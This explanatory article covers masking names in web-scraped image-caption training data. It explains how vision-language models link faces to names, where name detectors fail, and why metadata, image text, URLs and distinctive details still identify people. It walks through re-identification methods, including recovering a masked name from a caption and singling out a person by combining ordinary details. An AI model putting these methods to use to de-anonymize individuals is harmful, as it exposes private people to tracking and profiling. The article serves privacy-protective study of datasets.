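# Masking personal names in web-scraped training data, and why models can still identify people from their faces

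## Names, faces and the ways a person can be identified

Name masking replaces personal names in an image dataset's captions with a token or a general word before a model trains on the data. Developers use it on datasets scraped from the web, where the text beside a photograph often names the person in it. Google masked names in Conceptual 12M, a dataset of about 12 million captioned images that it released in 2021. Masking changes only the text, so faces remain in the photographs, and a model can learn a good deal about a face without being given a name. How much protection masking gives therefore depends on how models learn from images and text together, and on what "identifying" a person means.

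### What a scraper collects

The basic unit is the image-text pair: an image from the web and the text that accompanied it. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited a sample of DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion such pairs, and described one of them with the details altered to protect the people in it. It has these parts:

- **The image** shows a couple.
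- **The alt-text**, the description a web page attaches to an image for people who cannot see it, names a high-school student attending a queer event. Scraped datasets use alt-text as the caption.
- **The web address** leads to the news site that ran the picture.
- **The metadata** holds the image's size, a hash (a short code computed from the file) and similar technical fields. In CommonPool it also holds the coordinates of a box around each face that a detector found.

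The student had given the newspaper an interview and submitted the photograph, and presumably agreed to how the article used the name. The scraper drops the article and keeps the picture with its one line of text.

CommonPool can include a name with a face without its curators choosing to pair them. The curators started with snapshots of the web from 2014 to 2022 made by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages. They extracted image addresses and alt-text, downloaded the images, filtered out sexual and toxic material, removed duplicates and published a table of addresses, captions and metadata. To get the images, users run a script that downloads them again. The script also reads the Exif tags, which are fields that a camera or an editing program writes into the image file. Hong and colleagues found full names in the tags for the camera's owner and the artist, so an image can come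 with a name even when its caption contains none.

In the auditors' sample of 12.8 million image-caption pairs, detection software flagged names in 1.3 million captions, though many of the flags were wrong. The auditors also checked by hand 142 pairs that each linked a full name to a religion, race or sexual orientation, and 139 showed a human face. They found these pairs by searching for sensitive words, so the result is not an estimate for the whole dataset. In news photography, names and faces appear together often enough that researchers rely on the pattern. *Visually-Aware Context Modeling for News Image Captioning* (2023) uses it to improve captions, and *Weakly Supervised Face Naming with Symmetry-Enhanced Contrastive Loss* (2022) trains a model to match the names in a caption to the faces in the picture. But a caption can also name someone who isn't pictured, as one in the face-naming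 paper does with the politician Jesse Helms. A single pair can therefore mislead a model, which needs several pairs with the same name and face to learn whose face it is.

### How CLIP learns from pairs

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, is a type of model trained to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, and similar inputs get similar lists. CLIP has one encoder that produces embeddings for images and another that produces them for text. Both produce lists of the same length, so a photograph can be compared directly with a sentence.

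The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists when one treats them as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, write the score of an image $x$ against a caption $z_i$ as

$$\mathrm{sim}(x, z_i) = \frac{M_{img}(x) \cdot M_{text}(z_i)}{\lVert M_{img}(x)\rVert \, \lVert M_{text}(z_i)\rVert}\; e^{\tau}$$

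Here $M_{img}$ and $M_{text}$ are the image and text encoders. The numerator multiplies their two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator divides out the lists' lengths as vectors. The factor $e^{\tau}$ stretches the differences between scores. A softmax then turns the scores for all captions into probabilities that sum to one.

This example uses an invented photograph of a woman named Ada Brook at a lectern and three possible captions. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but the ones here contain two. The photograph's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), and the stretching factor is 10.

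| Caption | Embedding | Cosine similarity | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Brook speaks at the town hall | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 9.6 | 83% |
| Jane Holt speaks at the town hall | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 8.0 | 17% |
| A bowl of noodle soup | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 | under 0.01% |

Training starts with encoders that are bad at matching photographs to captions and adjusts them step by step, so that each photograph moves closer to its own caption and further from the others. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, shows this as a grid with a batch's images along one side and their texts along the other. A batch of $N$ pairs has $N$ correct matches on the diagonal and $N^2 - N$ wrong ones everywhere else. *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes the task as picking which of 32,768 texts belonged to a given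 image. A batch of that size has more than a billion wrong combinations, although the whole training set had only about 400 million pairs.

The model can easily rule out the soup caption without any knowledge of faces. The first and second captions differ only in the name, so the model can reliably choose between them only by linking Brook's face to the words "Ada Brook". The training objective also treats personal names like any other words. The caption in the paper's diagram is "Pepper the aussie pup", and training on it encourages a model to learn "Pepper" as much as "pup".

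Masking removes this choice by replacing both names with the same general token. The two town-hall captions then become the same sentence, with the same embedding and the same score, so the model can no longer learn from them whose face is whose.

### From matching to answering

CLIP can only score texts that somebody hands to it. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, and developers usually build one by attaching a vision encoder (the part that turns an image into numbers) to an existing language model. *LRCP* (2026) describes most current large models of this kind as a chain of vision encoder, projector and language model. LLaVA, an open model that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) presents as the minimal version, shows the steps:

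1. A CLIP image encoder turns the picture into embeddings, one for the whole image and one for each small patch of it.
2. The projector, a small network, converts these into lists of the size that the language model uses for words.
3. The language model reads the converted lists as if they were extra words placed before the user's question.
4. It then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

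To connect the parts, developers train on image-text pairs again, with a different objective. *LatentLens* (2026) gives it as a loss over the words of the caption, which in simplified form is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_t$ is the caption's next token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it and $x$ the image. The loss falls when the model gives the true next word a higher probability. If that word is a name, the model gets credit for predicting the name from the picture.

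Training recipes differ in which parts of the model they change at this stage. The basic recipe in *LatentLens* trains only the projector and keeps the encoder and the language model frozen. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes the more usual two-stage recipe, which trains the projector alone and then trains it together with the language model on instructions and answers. Either way, the finished model has learned from at least three sets of data: the encoder's image-text pairs, the language model's text, and the pairs used to connect the two. Masking names in one set does not change the others.

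### Four meanings of "identify"

People use the word for several abilities, and name masking bears on them very differently.

The most familiar way for a model to identify a person is to name a face unaided. A user uploads a photograph and asks who it is, and the model writes a name. To do this, the model must have seen the name in training and have some way to connect the face to it. The most direct connection comes from a picture of the face with the name in its caption, and this is the connection that masking removes.

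Choosing the right name from a list is easier, since the user supplies the candidates and the model only has to rank them. It is also the only form of naming that CLIP can do by itself. In OpenAI's test on celebrity photographs, CLIP picked the right name 59.2 percent of the time from 100 candidates and 43.3 percent from 1,000, where random guessing would be right 1 and 0.1 percent of the time. This too depends on names in the training text. But a model can also beat chance without recognising anyone, by ruling out names that do not fit the person's apparent sex or origin. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest drawing the wrong names from the same culture as the right one, which removes much of this advantage.

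A system needs no names to recognise that two photographs show the same person. It compares their image embeddings and accepts the match if they are close enough. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) tested general-purpose models on this task with Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of portraits, using a strict threshold that let only one in 10,000 pairs of different people pass as a match. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, accepted 64.97 percent of the true matches when given tight crops of the face and 81.73 percent when the crops included more of the surroundings, so some of its skill comes from something other than the face. Models built for face recognition clearly outperformed the general ones on harder benchmarks. But even a mediocre matcher can be used to name people if somebody gives it a labelled gallery, meaning a set of photographs with known names to compare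 a new face against. Masking names in the training captions does not prevent this, because the names come from the gallery.

The last ability is working out who someone is from their surroundings or a description, sometimes without using the face. One masked caption that Google printed as a sample from Conceptual 12M describes its unnamed subject as the first US president to attend a tournament at a particular sumo arena, which is enough to find his name with a web search. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) cites a study in which vision-language models inferred private attributes with 76.4 percent accuracy from images that showed no people. It also cites tests of OpenAI's o3, a model that stronger ones have since replaced. Given web search and a zoom tool, o3 located photographs taken at private homes with a median error of 1.09 kilometres. A location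 doesn't identify a person by itself, but it considerably narrows the list of possible people. To name someone this way, a model needs the name to appear in the language model's training text or in a search result, but not in the photograph's caption.

Two of the four abilities, naming a person unaided and choosing from a list, draw on names in the training text, so masking could plausibly weaken only these two.

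### From learnability to privacy

Google's researchers first took names out of captions because the names made captions hard to learn. Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Conceptual Captions*, built a dataset of about 3.3 million image-caption pairs from alt-text to train models that describe images. Most of the alt-text that passed their filters contained proper names of people, venues or places. Google's web page for the dataset, *Creating Conceptual Captions*, gives two objections to these names. Some can't be inferred from the image, since a photograph of a concert crowd may not show which city it is in. Even when the image does contain enough information, it is extremely difficult for a model to learn such fine distinctions while also learning to write fluent sentences.

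The team therefore wrote software that replaced names with general words or removed them. "Former Miss World Priyanka Chopra on the red carpet" became "actor on the red carpet", and "Italian cuisine" became "cuisine". In *Conceptual Captions*, the blog post that announced the dataset, Sharma and Soricut (2018) proposed that a system that needed names should get them in a separate task, perhaps from GPS data or text visible in the image.

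Three years later the purpose of the data had changed. Researchers were using Conceptual Captions to pre-train general models, a job for which it had never been meant, and Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptual 12M*, set out to build something better suited. Their intuition was that harder text would give a model more to carry over to other tasks, so they kept the alt-text as raw as they could. Places, organisations, dates and numbers all stayed in. Words such as "toronto" and "2019", which the 2018 rules had removed, came back in large numbers. The one exception was personal names, celebrities' included. Replacing those, they wrote, was "necessary to protect the privacy of the individuals in these images". The rule changed about a quarter of all the captions. (How the software finds and replaces the names is the subject of the next section.)

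When the aim is to make captions easier to learn, a missed name is only a little noise among millions of examples, but now that masking is meant to protect people, it leaves the person named without the one protection on offer. The new rule also removes less than the old one. The 2018 edit removed Chopra's title along with her name. A rule that replaces only the name would leave "Former Miss World" beside her photograph, and few people fit that description. Changpinyo and colleagues tested their dataset on captioning and image retrieval, but did not test whether a model trained on the masked captions could still identify a person by name from their face.

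## Detecting and replacing names in captions

To mask names in captions, developers first find them with named entity recognition, software that marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text. If the software misses a name, the caption goes into training unchanged. Developers also have to choose what to replace each name with, and that choice affects how much a model can learn from the caption.

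### One caption, step by step

Take the invented caption "Mayor Ada Brook opens Jordan Street library". A typical program does the following:

1. It splits the caption into tokens. Here every word is one token, though real systems often cut rare words, including rare names, into pieces.
2. A trained model gives each token a score for each possible label, such as "person" or "place".
3. The program keeps the tokens whose score passes a threshold and joins neighbouring ones into a span.
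4. It replaces the span.

These are invented scores for the label "person":

| Mayor | Ada | Brook | opens | Jordan | Street | library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the result is "Mayor PERSON opens Jordan Street library". With a threshold of 0.3, the program also mistakes "Jordan" for a person's name and masks it. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of real names that the detector finds, and usually lowers precision, the share of its detections that are real names. Many studies report only F1, a kind of average of the two that is 1 for a perfect detector and falls towards 0 if either is poor.

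OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a free detector released in 2026, labels each token to find spans of text that contain any of eight categories of private information. As de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, a token can begin a span, continue it, end it or form a whole span by itself. Eight categories with four positions each, plus one label for ordinary text, make 33 labels. Picking the best label for each token separately could give an ending without a beginning, so the software scores whole sequences of labels and picks the best valid one. Users can adjust this scoring to favour recall or precision.

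### Google's two pipelines

The 2018 pipeline for Conceptual Captions replaced names with general words, so "Harrison Ford" and "Calista Flockhart" both became "actor". It also deleted dates, replaced digits with a # sign and repaired the grammar, changing "artist and artist" to "artists". Sharma and Soricut then kept only the general words with more than 100 mentions. There were about 16,000, including "person", "actor" and "player".

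Conceptual 12M uses a simpler rule. Changpinyo and colleagues ran the captions through Google Cloud's language service and replaced every entity it labelled as a Person with the token PERSON, which the dataset prints in angle brackets. This changed a quarter of the captions, or roughly 3.1 million of 12.4 million.

That figure counts the captions in which the service found something. It doesn't show how many names the service missed, and the description of the masking step gives neither recall nor precision. Two annotators rated 100 of the captions, but for how well the text fitted the image.

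The paper's first figure contains what looks like a false detection. One of its sample pictures shows jellyfish, and the caption is a string of hashtags and search phrases that includes "Capricorn And PERSON". The figure doesn't show the original word, but the caption lists star signs and sea life, so it probably wasn't a person's name. The paper's word counts also suggest that some names of fictional characters were not replaced. "Luffy", a cartoon pirate, appears 152 times in the finished dataset and "pooh" 7,286 times. These names don't affect anyone's privacy, and the service may not class fictional characters as people.

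### How Presidio combines patterns and names

Microsoft Presidio is an open-source toolkit for removing personal data, and researchers often use it as the baseline for newer detectors. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) describes how Presidio reads a text and returns a list of detections, each with a type, a position and a score. It finds email addresses and card numbers with patterns that describe the shape of a string, and scores these matches 0.85 or 1, depending on whether a built-in checksum is correct. Names have no fixed shape, so Presidio finds them with spaCy, a language-processing library with a trained entity model. The scores are rules of thumb, so a score of 0.85 does not mean the detection is right 85 percent of the time.

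In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested four designs on 100 synthetic resumes containing 900 pieces of personal data, to measure what the trained model adds. One design used only patterns and a search for the applicant's own name, which the system knew in advance. It caught 800 pieces but missed the 100 names of applicants' references, because no pattern matches a name that the system doesn't already have. The other three designs used spaCy and caught all 900.

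A perfect score on this test is weak evidence that the method would work on web captions. The resumes shared one layout and drew on ten first names, ten surnames and five references. Before the test, the team had also cut off detected names at line breaks and added a stop-list, because spaCy took the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person. The stop-list cancels any detection that contains a listed word, so the name of a reference called Jack would not be replaced.

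The speed figures do apply to captions. The fastest design that used spaCy took about 13 milliseconds per resume on an ordinary processor. At that rate, one core would process 12.4 million texts in about two days. The 12.8 billion pairs of CommonPool would take about 2,000 core-days, which is affordable for a company that trains large models.

### What detectors miss

On real documents the same tools do much worse. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested name removal on 1,067 American police narratives of at least 250 words. They used a language model to look for leftover names and corrected its verdicts with a sample of human labels. Presidio left at least one name in 71.3 percent of the narratives, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter did so in 66.6 percent. The team's own tool, which prompts a large language model to redact the text, left at least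 one in 2.1 percent. That rate may be too low because the team had improved its instructions on the same reports, but the gap is very large.

Captions in Conceptual 12M average about 20 words, so they give a detector fewer chances to fail than a police narrative does, but they also contain few clues. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic English examples, the Privacy Filter found 99.4 percent of names that came just after a phrase announcing a name, and 88.5 percent of names that stood alone. Alt-text seldom includes such a phrase.

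**Ambiguous names.** *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of something else. The surname Adomite, for instance, is one letter different from the mineral adamite. Each name appears in five two-sentence texts that could be about a person or a thing. The paper also tests 200 popular American first names for comparison. The table gives the share of names that each detector found. Flair is an open-source entity recogniser, PrivateAI is a commercial tool, and the others are language models.

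| Kind of name | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Flair | PrivateAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular first names | 97% | 99.6% | 99% | 97% | 99.5% |
| All ambiguous names | 72% | 86% | 81% | 83% | 72% |
| Resembling a place | 87% | 98% | 97% | 93% | 99% |
| Resembling an organisation | 59% | 65% | 68% | 83% | 65% |
| Resembling a mineral | 12% | 58% | 47% | 41% | 18% |

These texts are deliberately hard, and human volunteers recognised only about two thirds of a selection of the names that models often got wrong. The language models are no longer the newest, and Pham and colleagues found that recall generally improved from one generation to the next. Still, a detector that performs almost perfectly on common names can miss most of the people in a less common group.

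**Other languages.** The published figures for OpenAI's filter seem to conflict. In the company's synthetic tests, the filter found 89 percent of private items in Russian text and 86 percent in Arabic. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested it on names in news and encyclopedia text and measured an F1 of 0.03 for Ukrainian and 0.04 for Farsi. The score was only 0.40 for English and below 0.1 for Italian and Portuguese.

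The two tests measured different things. OpenAI's figures cover every category, and an email address looks much the same in any language, so the overall score can be good even if the score for names is poor. The company also defines its label as the name of a *private* person, while encyclopedias are mostly about public figures. Uppala attributes the low scores to unfamiliar kinds of text, but that definition could be part of the reason. The definition matters to anyone who wants to copy Google's rule, which covers celebrities too.

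**Partial names, tags and usernames.** *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio found 23 percent of the personal details written in full and 2 percent of those written in part, such as "J. Smith". Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, found 84 percent of the partial ones. These figures cover 51 kinds of personal data, only a few of which are names.

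The nearest measurement for lower-case tags comes from payment requests made by AI agents. Stantchev generated 2,000 of these requests and inserted names in eleven forms, including "john-smith", "john_smith" and "Garcia, Maria". Presidio found about 55 percent of the names. Hashtags and file names join words in similar ways, so Presidio's recall on them is probably no better.

Usernames are even harder to detect. Pham and colleagues tested three language models on more than 4,000 Reddit usernames that look like ordinary hyphenated phrases, and the best model found 37 percent of them. The same model found 87 percent of the usernames of the 200 most active accounts.

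Sloppy writing has a smaller effect. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports F1 scores for detecting all personal data in several kinds of messy text. On run-on text, spaCy scored 0.68, Presidio 0.79 and the language model Qwen 0.87. On text that mixes languages, the scores were 0.66, 0.73 and 0.82. Qwen also did well on informal writing overall, but there it sometimes missed people's names entirely.

Detectors are more likely to miss names that are uncommon, look like other words, or follow conventions that were rare in their training data. OpenAI warns of this in its model card, which lists initials and regional naming customs among the likely misses. The most direct evidence on ethnicity is older and comes from *Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022), which tested three masking systems on customer-service messages with names inserted. Error rates were highest for names associated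 with Black people and with Asian or Pacific Islander people.

Detectors don't always have this kind of gap. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) tested detectors for medical notes and found that swapping one set of names for another did not significantly change recall. The way a name was written mattered more. One of the study's two models did worst on initials, and the other did worst on first names alone.

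Medical detectors also show the value of training on the kind of text to be masked. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026) fine-tuned ten models on 1,000 American hospital records, and the models found between 93 and 99 percent of British, Australian and Canadian identifiers in such records. General tools do poorly on unfamiliar text. In *PIIBench* (2026), a benchmark pooled from several sources, Presidio and spaCy both scored an F1 of about 0.26 on person names. A developer who plans to mask web captions would benefit from labeling about a thousand by hand, training a detector on some of them and measuring its recall on the rest.

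### How misses add up

A person can appear in many captions, and masking fails for that person if the name survives in enough of them to learn from. Suppose a detector finds each mention with probability $r$ and its errors are independent of one another. The chance that someone with $n$ captions keeps a name in at least one of them is

$$P = 1 - r^{n}$$

With a recall of 95 percent and 20 captions, that is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent.

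| Recall | 1 caption | 5 captions | 20 captions | 75 captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 53% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 98% |
| 80% | 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The detector would need a recall of about 99.93 percent to bring the risk down to 5 percent for someone with 75 captions. The same arithmetic could help explain Presidio's result on the police reports, since a detector with 95 percent recall would still leave a name in 71 percent of narratives if each contained about 24 mentions.

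One caption that still contains a person's name may do little harm. At 95 percent recall, a person named in 75 captions will still be named in about four of them on average. The section on testing trained models covers how many such captions it takes for a model to learn to identify someone from their face.

The formula also wrongly assumes that the detector's errors are independent across mentions. Suppose 1,000 people have 20 captions each, and the detector misses 1,000 of the 20,000 mentions, or 5 percent. If the errors are independent, they affect about 640 people, most of whom keep their name in only one or two captions. If the detector instead misses the same names every time, 50 people keep their names in all 20 captions and the other 950 are fully masked, even though recall is still 95 percent.

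Real detectors fall somewhere in between. Pham and colleagues checked whether detectors classified a name the same way in all five texts. For popular names, they did so about 95 percent of the time or more. For ambiguous names, most detectors changed their classification on at least a tenth, so the surrounding words also matter. But when recall for a group is as low as GPT-5's 12 percent for mineral-like names, someone in that group with 20 such captions would keep their name in about 18 of them, even if the misses were independent.

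A detector's errors also repeat across copied captions. If thirty news sites run a press photograph with the same caption, a deterministic detector will miss the name in all thirty copies or in none.

A second pass could catch many names that the detector finds in some captions but misses in others. Walia and colleagues' tool keeps a list of the names it has already found and uses it on later parts of a case. A dataset developer could likewise collect every name that the detector found at least once and search all the captions for it. If the detector's errors were independent, it would at least once find the name of almost everyone who appears in 20 captions. However, the search would also match "May" and "Brown" where they are ordinary words, and it would still miss any name that the detector never finds.

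### What to put in a name's place

Here is the library caption after each of six treatments:

| Treatment | Caption afterwards |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Mayor opens Jordan Street library |
| Fixed token | Mayor PERSON opens Jordan Street library |
| General word | politician opens library |
| Consistent false name | Mayor Nora Field opens Jordan Street library |
| Machine-written caption | A woman in a blue coat cuts a ribbon outside a brick building |
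| Dropping the pair | (no caption and no image) |

Deleting names is the simplest treatment, but it tends to leave broken sentences. "Ada Brook and Jane Holt at the beach" becomes "and at the beach", which no longer indicates that there are people in the picture. A model can still connect a face with whatever remains in the caption, such as the title of mayor. An auditor also can't see where the software removed something, which makes false detections hard to spot.

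A fixed token keeps the sentence intact and shows where a person is mentioned, without giving the model a way to tell faces apart. But when a caption mentions two people, the model can't tell which of them did what. Yashwant and colleagues ease this problem in documents by giving each distinct name its own numbered token. The applicant's full name is PERSON_1 wherever it appears, and the reference's name gets another number. The applicant's first name by itself counts as a different name, so it gets a separate number. In an image dataset, the numbering would have to restart with every caption, because if Brook were PERSON_1 in all of her photographs, the token would work as her name.

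General words read more naturally and give a captioning model a sensible word to write. They also add information about the person. A model trained on many pairs like Harrison Ford's face and the word "actor" may learn to infer jobs from looks. The software also has to identify Ford to choose "actor", so a private person would probably become "person". In Google's version, the captions lost a lot of other detail along with the names. "Sumo" appears once in Conceptual Captions and 661 times in Conceptual 12M, partly because the newer dataset is larger and partly because it did not replace such words.

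A consistent false name keeps the captions fluent and people distinct, but it is the weakest protection of the six if the same false name is used for a person throughout the dataset. The model can then learn Brook's face as "Nora Field" just as well as it would have learned it as "Ada Brook". Anyone with a photograph they know shows Brook can ask the model who is in it and learn that "Nora Field" is Brook. A single missed caption can also reveal the link, because it puts her real name beside the same face. Choosing a new false name for every caption avoids this, but it teaches the model random names for faces.

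Invented names also make checking harder. One tool that Walia and colleagues tested replaces real names with invented ones. They had to change these to neutral placeholders before counting leaks, because their checking model would otherwise have mistaken the invented names for real ones.

A developer can avoid using a name detector by discarding the alt-text, including the name, title and place, and having a captioning model describe the image instead. But if that model learned from captions with names, it may recognise a famous face and write the name back in. The new captions also lose information found only on the web page, so a general description might call a mangosteen a purple fruit.

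Dropping the image-caption pair is the only one of these treatments that also removes the face. For Conceptual 12M, it would have discarded about a quarter of the data, presumably mostly pictures of people, and every false detection would also have discarded an image. Changpinyo and colleagues found that models did better when trained on larger random subsets of the dataset. Losing mainly photographs of people would probably hurt more than losing the same number of images at random, at least for tasks that involve people. If the detector misses a name, the name and its picture both stay in the dataset.

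For a general image model, a fixed token seems the most reasonable default of the six. It takes little work, keeps the rest of the caption, and gives the model no label that belongs to one person. It is unclear how much the tokens reduce the data's usefulness. Models trained first on Conceptual 12M scored 87.4 on a standard captioning test, against 73.2 for models trained on Conceptual Captions, so the tokens did not ruin the data. But the datasets differ in size and many other ways, and the comparison doesn't include a version of Conceptual 12M with the names left in.

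### When removal exposes something else

Removing personal data from a training set can change what a model memorises from the remaining data. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) showed this with email addresses in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They inserted real addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails, into Wikipedia text, using each address once. They then fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on this text, gave it 25,000 prompts and recorded every training address it produced.

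Next they deleted those addresses from the data and fine-tuned the original model again. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first model had not. The researchers repeated the cycle until, after four rounds, the same prompts produced no more. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Because training involves chance, they trained five more models on the unchanged data as a check. These revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a deletion.

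The newly exposed addresses were already nearly as predictable to the first model as the ones it wrote out, and much more predictable than those that no model ever produced. Once the easiest addresses were gone, later models wrote out the next easiest.

Removing personal data still reduced leakage overall, although removing only some of it shifted part of the risk to the people whose data remained. In a separate experiment, adding more addresses made the existing ones easier to extract, in one case by a factor of more than seven. A model trained on all the addresses leaked 283 of them, compared with 57 for a model trained on half.

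Name masking is always partial, so the same thing could happen to people whose names the detector misses. This is a guess, because the experiments were rather different. They used text models and email addresses, and they deleted the data, whereas masking replaces it with a token. A developer can check for this by retesting the model after every round of masking, both with people who were exposed before and with people who were not.

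### What the documentation tells users

The documentation for Conceptual 12M states that Google masked names, but not how well the masking worked. In the paper's statement on wider effects, Changpinyo and colleagues describe the masking as "replacing each person name", although software can replace only the names it detects. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, repeats the paper's account. The page's sections on biases and other known limitations say only that more information is needed.

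Borkar and colleagues cite Google's report on its Gemma 2 language models as an example of a developer filtering personal information from training data, and add that some of that information may remain despite such filters.

OpenAI is more explicit about its detector. de Bourcy and colleagues list preparing training data as one of its uses and publish its recall for names, results by language and known weaknesses. They tell users not to treat it as a guarantee of anonymity and to test it on their own kind of text first. The equivalent for a masked image dataset would be to publish the detector's recall on a hand-checked sample of captions, with separate figures for different groups of names.

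## What still points to a person once the caption is masked

Besides captions, a web-scraped dataset can hold names in the pictures themselves, in the data that cameras write into image files, and in web addresses. Even when no name remains, a caption can describe someone so exactly that it fits nobody else, and the picture can also identify that person.

### Names outside the caption

Hong and colleagues audited a random 0.1 percent of CommonPool. They downloaded the images in April 2025 with the dataset's own script, though 21.4 percent failed to download. They used optical character recognition to extract any writing in the remaining images as text, then ran Presidio on that text and the captions. The table shows how many image-caption pairs Presidio flagged.

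| Kind of personal data | In captions | In the images' visible text |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |
| Addresses | 370,000 | 1.4 million |
| Dates and times | 500,000 | 880,000 |
| Email addresses | 16,000 | 3,000 |

Many of these flags are wrong. For example, Presidio flagged random strings of letters and digits as identity numbers, so the auditors used the flags only to decide what to inspect by hand. Still, it flagged names in two and a half times as many images as captions. If only one in ten of those image flags were right, the full dataset would contain about 330 million images with someone's name in them.

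Google masked names only in captions, but a vision encoder takes in the whole picture, including any writing, which many models can read. In *MultiPriv*, a benchmark of privacy risks in vision-language models, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to extract private information from images such as documents. The best model got it exactly right 56 percent of the time. Hong and colleagues found screenshots of profile pictures with full names. A model that trains on such an image gets the face and the name together, even if the caption is masked. It is unclear how often a model learns to recognise someone this way.

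Résumés are an extreme case, since one image can hold a name, a photograph, a home address and a work history. The auditors estimated their number in three steps:

1. They searched the images' text for words such as "resume" and "cover letter", which gave 3,634 images that they could download.
2. They removed everything that was illegible, obviously fake or not a résumé, which left 805.
3. They looked for each person online. They counted a match only if a LinkedIn profile or news page with the same name shared at least three more details with the résumé, such as a city, a job title and a graduation year. This left 168.

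The sample is a thousandth of the dataset, so its 168 résumés scale up to about 168,000 in the whole. Hong and colleagues estimate between 136,000 and 200,000, allowing for chance in the sampling. The true figure is probably higher, because the third step excluded people without a public profile, and a search of the captions found about 14,000 more candidates that the team could not check in full.

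Of the 168 résumés, 112 included a physical address. Some also gave details of other people, such as references or the applicant's children. Twenty of the résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site, so an applicant who deletes the original may leave copies behind.

Camera metadata can hold a location as well as the owner's name. About 102,000 images in the sample had location tags. The auditors reread the tags of 5,000 of these images and found exact coordinates in 28.6 percent. About 6 percent of the images with coordinates also had a full name in their tags. At these rates, around 29 million images in the full dataset would have exact coordinates, and nearly 2 million of those would also have a name.

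An image's web address can also contain the person's name. Websites often build an image's file name from a headline or caption, so the picture of Ada Brook could be called "ada-brook-opens-library.jpg". CommonPool and Conceptual 12M both come as tables of addresses and captions, so a masked caption can sit in the same row as an address that still contains the name. Hong and colleagues used the addresses to trace what kinds of site the images came from and didn't count the names in them, so it is hard to tell how common this is. Even an address without a name can lead to the website that published the picture, and from there to the article.

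Metadata and addresses expose people to anyone who downloads the dataset, but normally not to the model, because standard training uses only the pixels and the caption. A developer can delete the metadata very easily. The addresses are harder to remove from a public dataset, since users need them to fetch the images. Names written in the images are visible to both the downloader and the model. To remove them, a developer would have to find the writing, run a name detector on it and blur the matches. Any name missed in the first two steps would stay visible.

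### Details that single out one person

In the sumo caption that Changpinyo and colleagues printed, "PERSON was the first US president to attend a tournament" at the Ryogoku Kokugikan, an arena in Tokyo. A reader can recover the missing name in a few steps:

1. Only 44 people had been US president by May 2020, when Google collected the captions.
2. The present arena opened in 1985, and six presidents held office between then and 2020.
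3. Only one of them can have been the first to attend. Donald Trump went on 26 May 2019, during a state visit to Japan, and handed the winner a trophy. News agencies covered the visit, including AFP, which the caption credits for the photograph.

Words such as "first", "only" and "youngest" make a description fit one person, however large the group. So does the title of an office that one person holds at a time. "Mayor PERSON opens Jordan Street library" identifies Ada Brook to anyone who can work out the town and the year.

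Most people hold no such office, but a few ordinary details can be just as revealing. A quasi-identifier is a detail that names nobody but, combined with others, singles out one person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known result, Latanya Sweeney's 2000 finding that a zip code, birth date and gender are together enough to single out 87 percent of the US population. A rough calculation shows why the share is so high. A zip code might have 8,000 residents, but there are about 58,000 combinations of gender and birth date over 80 years, so most residents share theirs with nobody else in the zip code.

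Captions seldom give birth dates, but they give other identifying details. An invented example is "PERSON, who teaches chemistry at Aldermouth High School, with her twin daughters after the 2019 Harbour Run". Suppose Aldermouth has 60,000 inhabitants and its high school has 80 teachers.

| Detail | People who still fit | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 8.2 billion | |
| Lives in Aldermouth | 60,000 | 17.1 |
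| Teaches at the high school | 80 | 9.6 |
| Teaches chemistry | 4 | 4.3 |
| Is a woman | 2 | 1.0 |
| Has twin daughters | 1 | 1.0 |

The last column measures how much each detail narrows the search. If a share $p$ of the remaining people fit a detail, it provides

$$b = \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

bits of information. A detail that halves the group gives one bit, and one that only a thousandth of the group share gives about ten. Singling out one person among 8.2 billion takes 33 bits, which is what the five details add up to. None of them is unusual. Most of the information comes from the town and the school, which a caption writer would include without a second thought.

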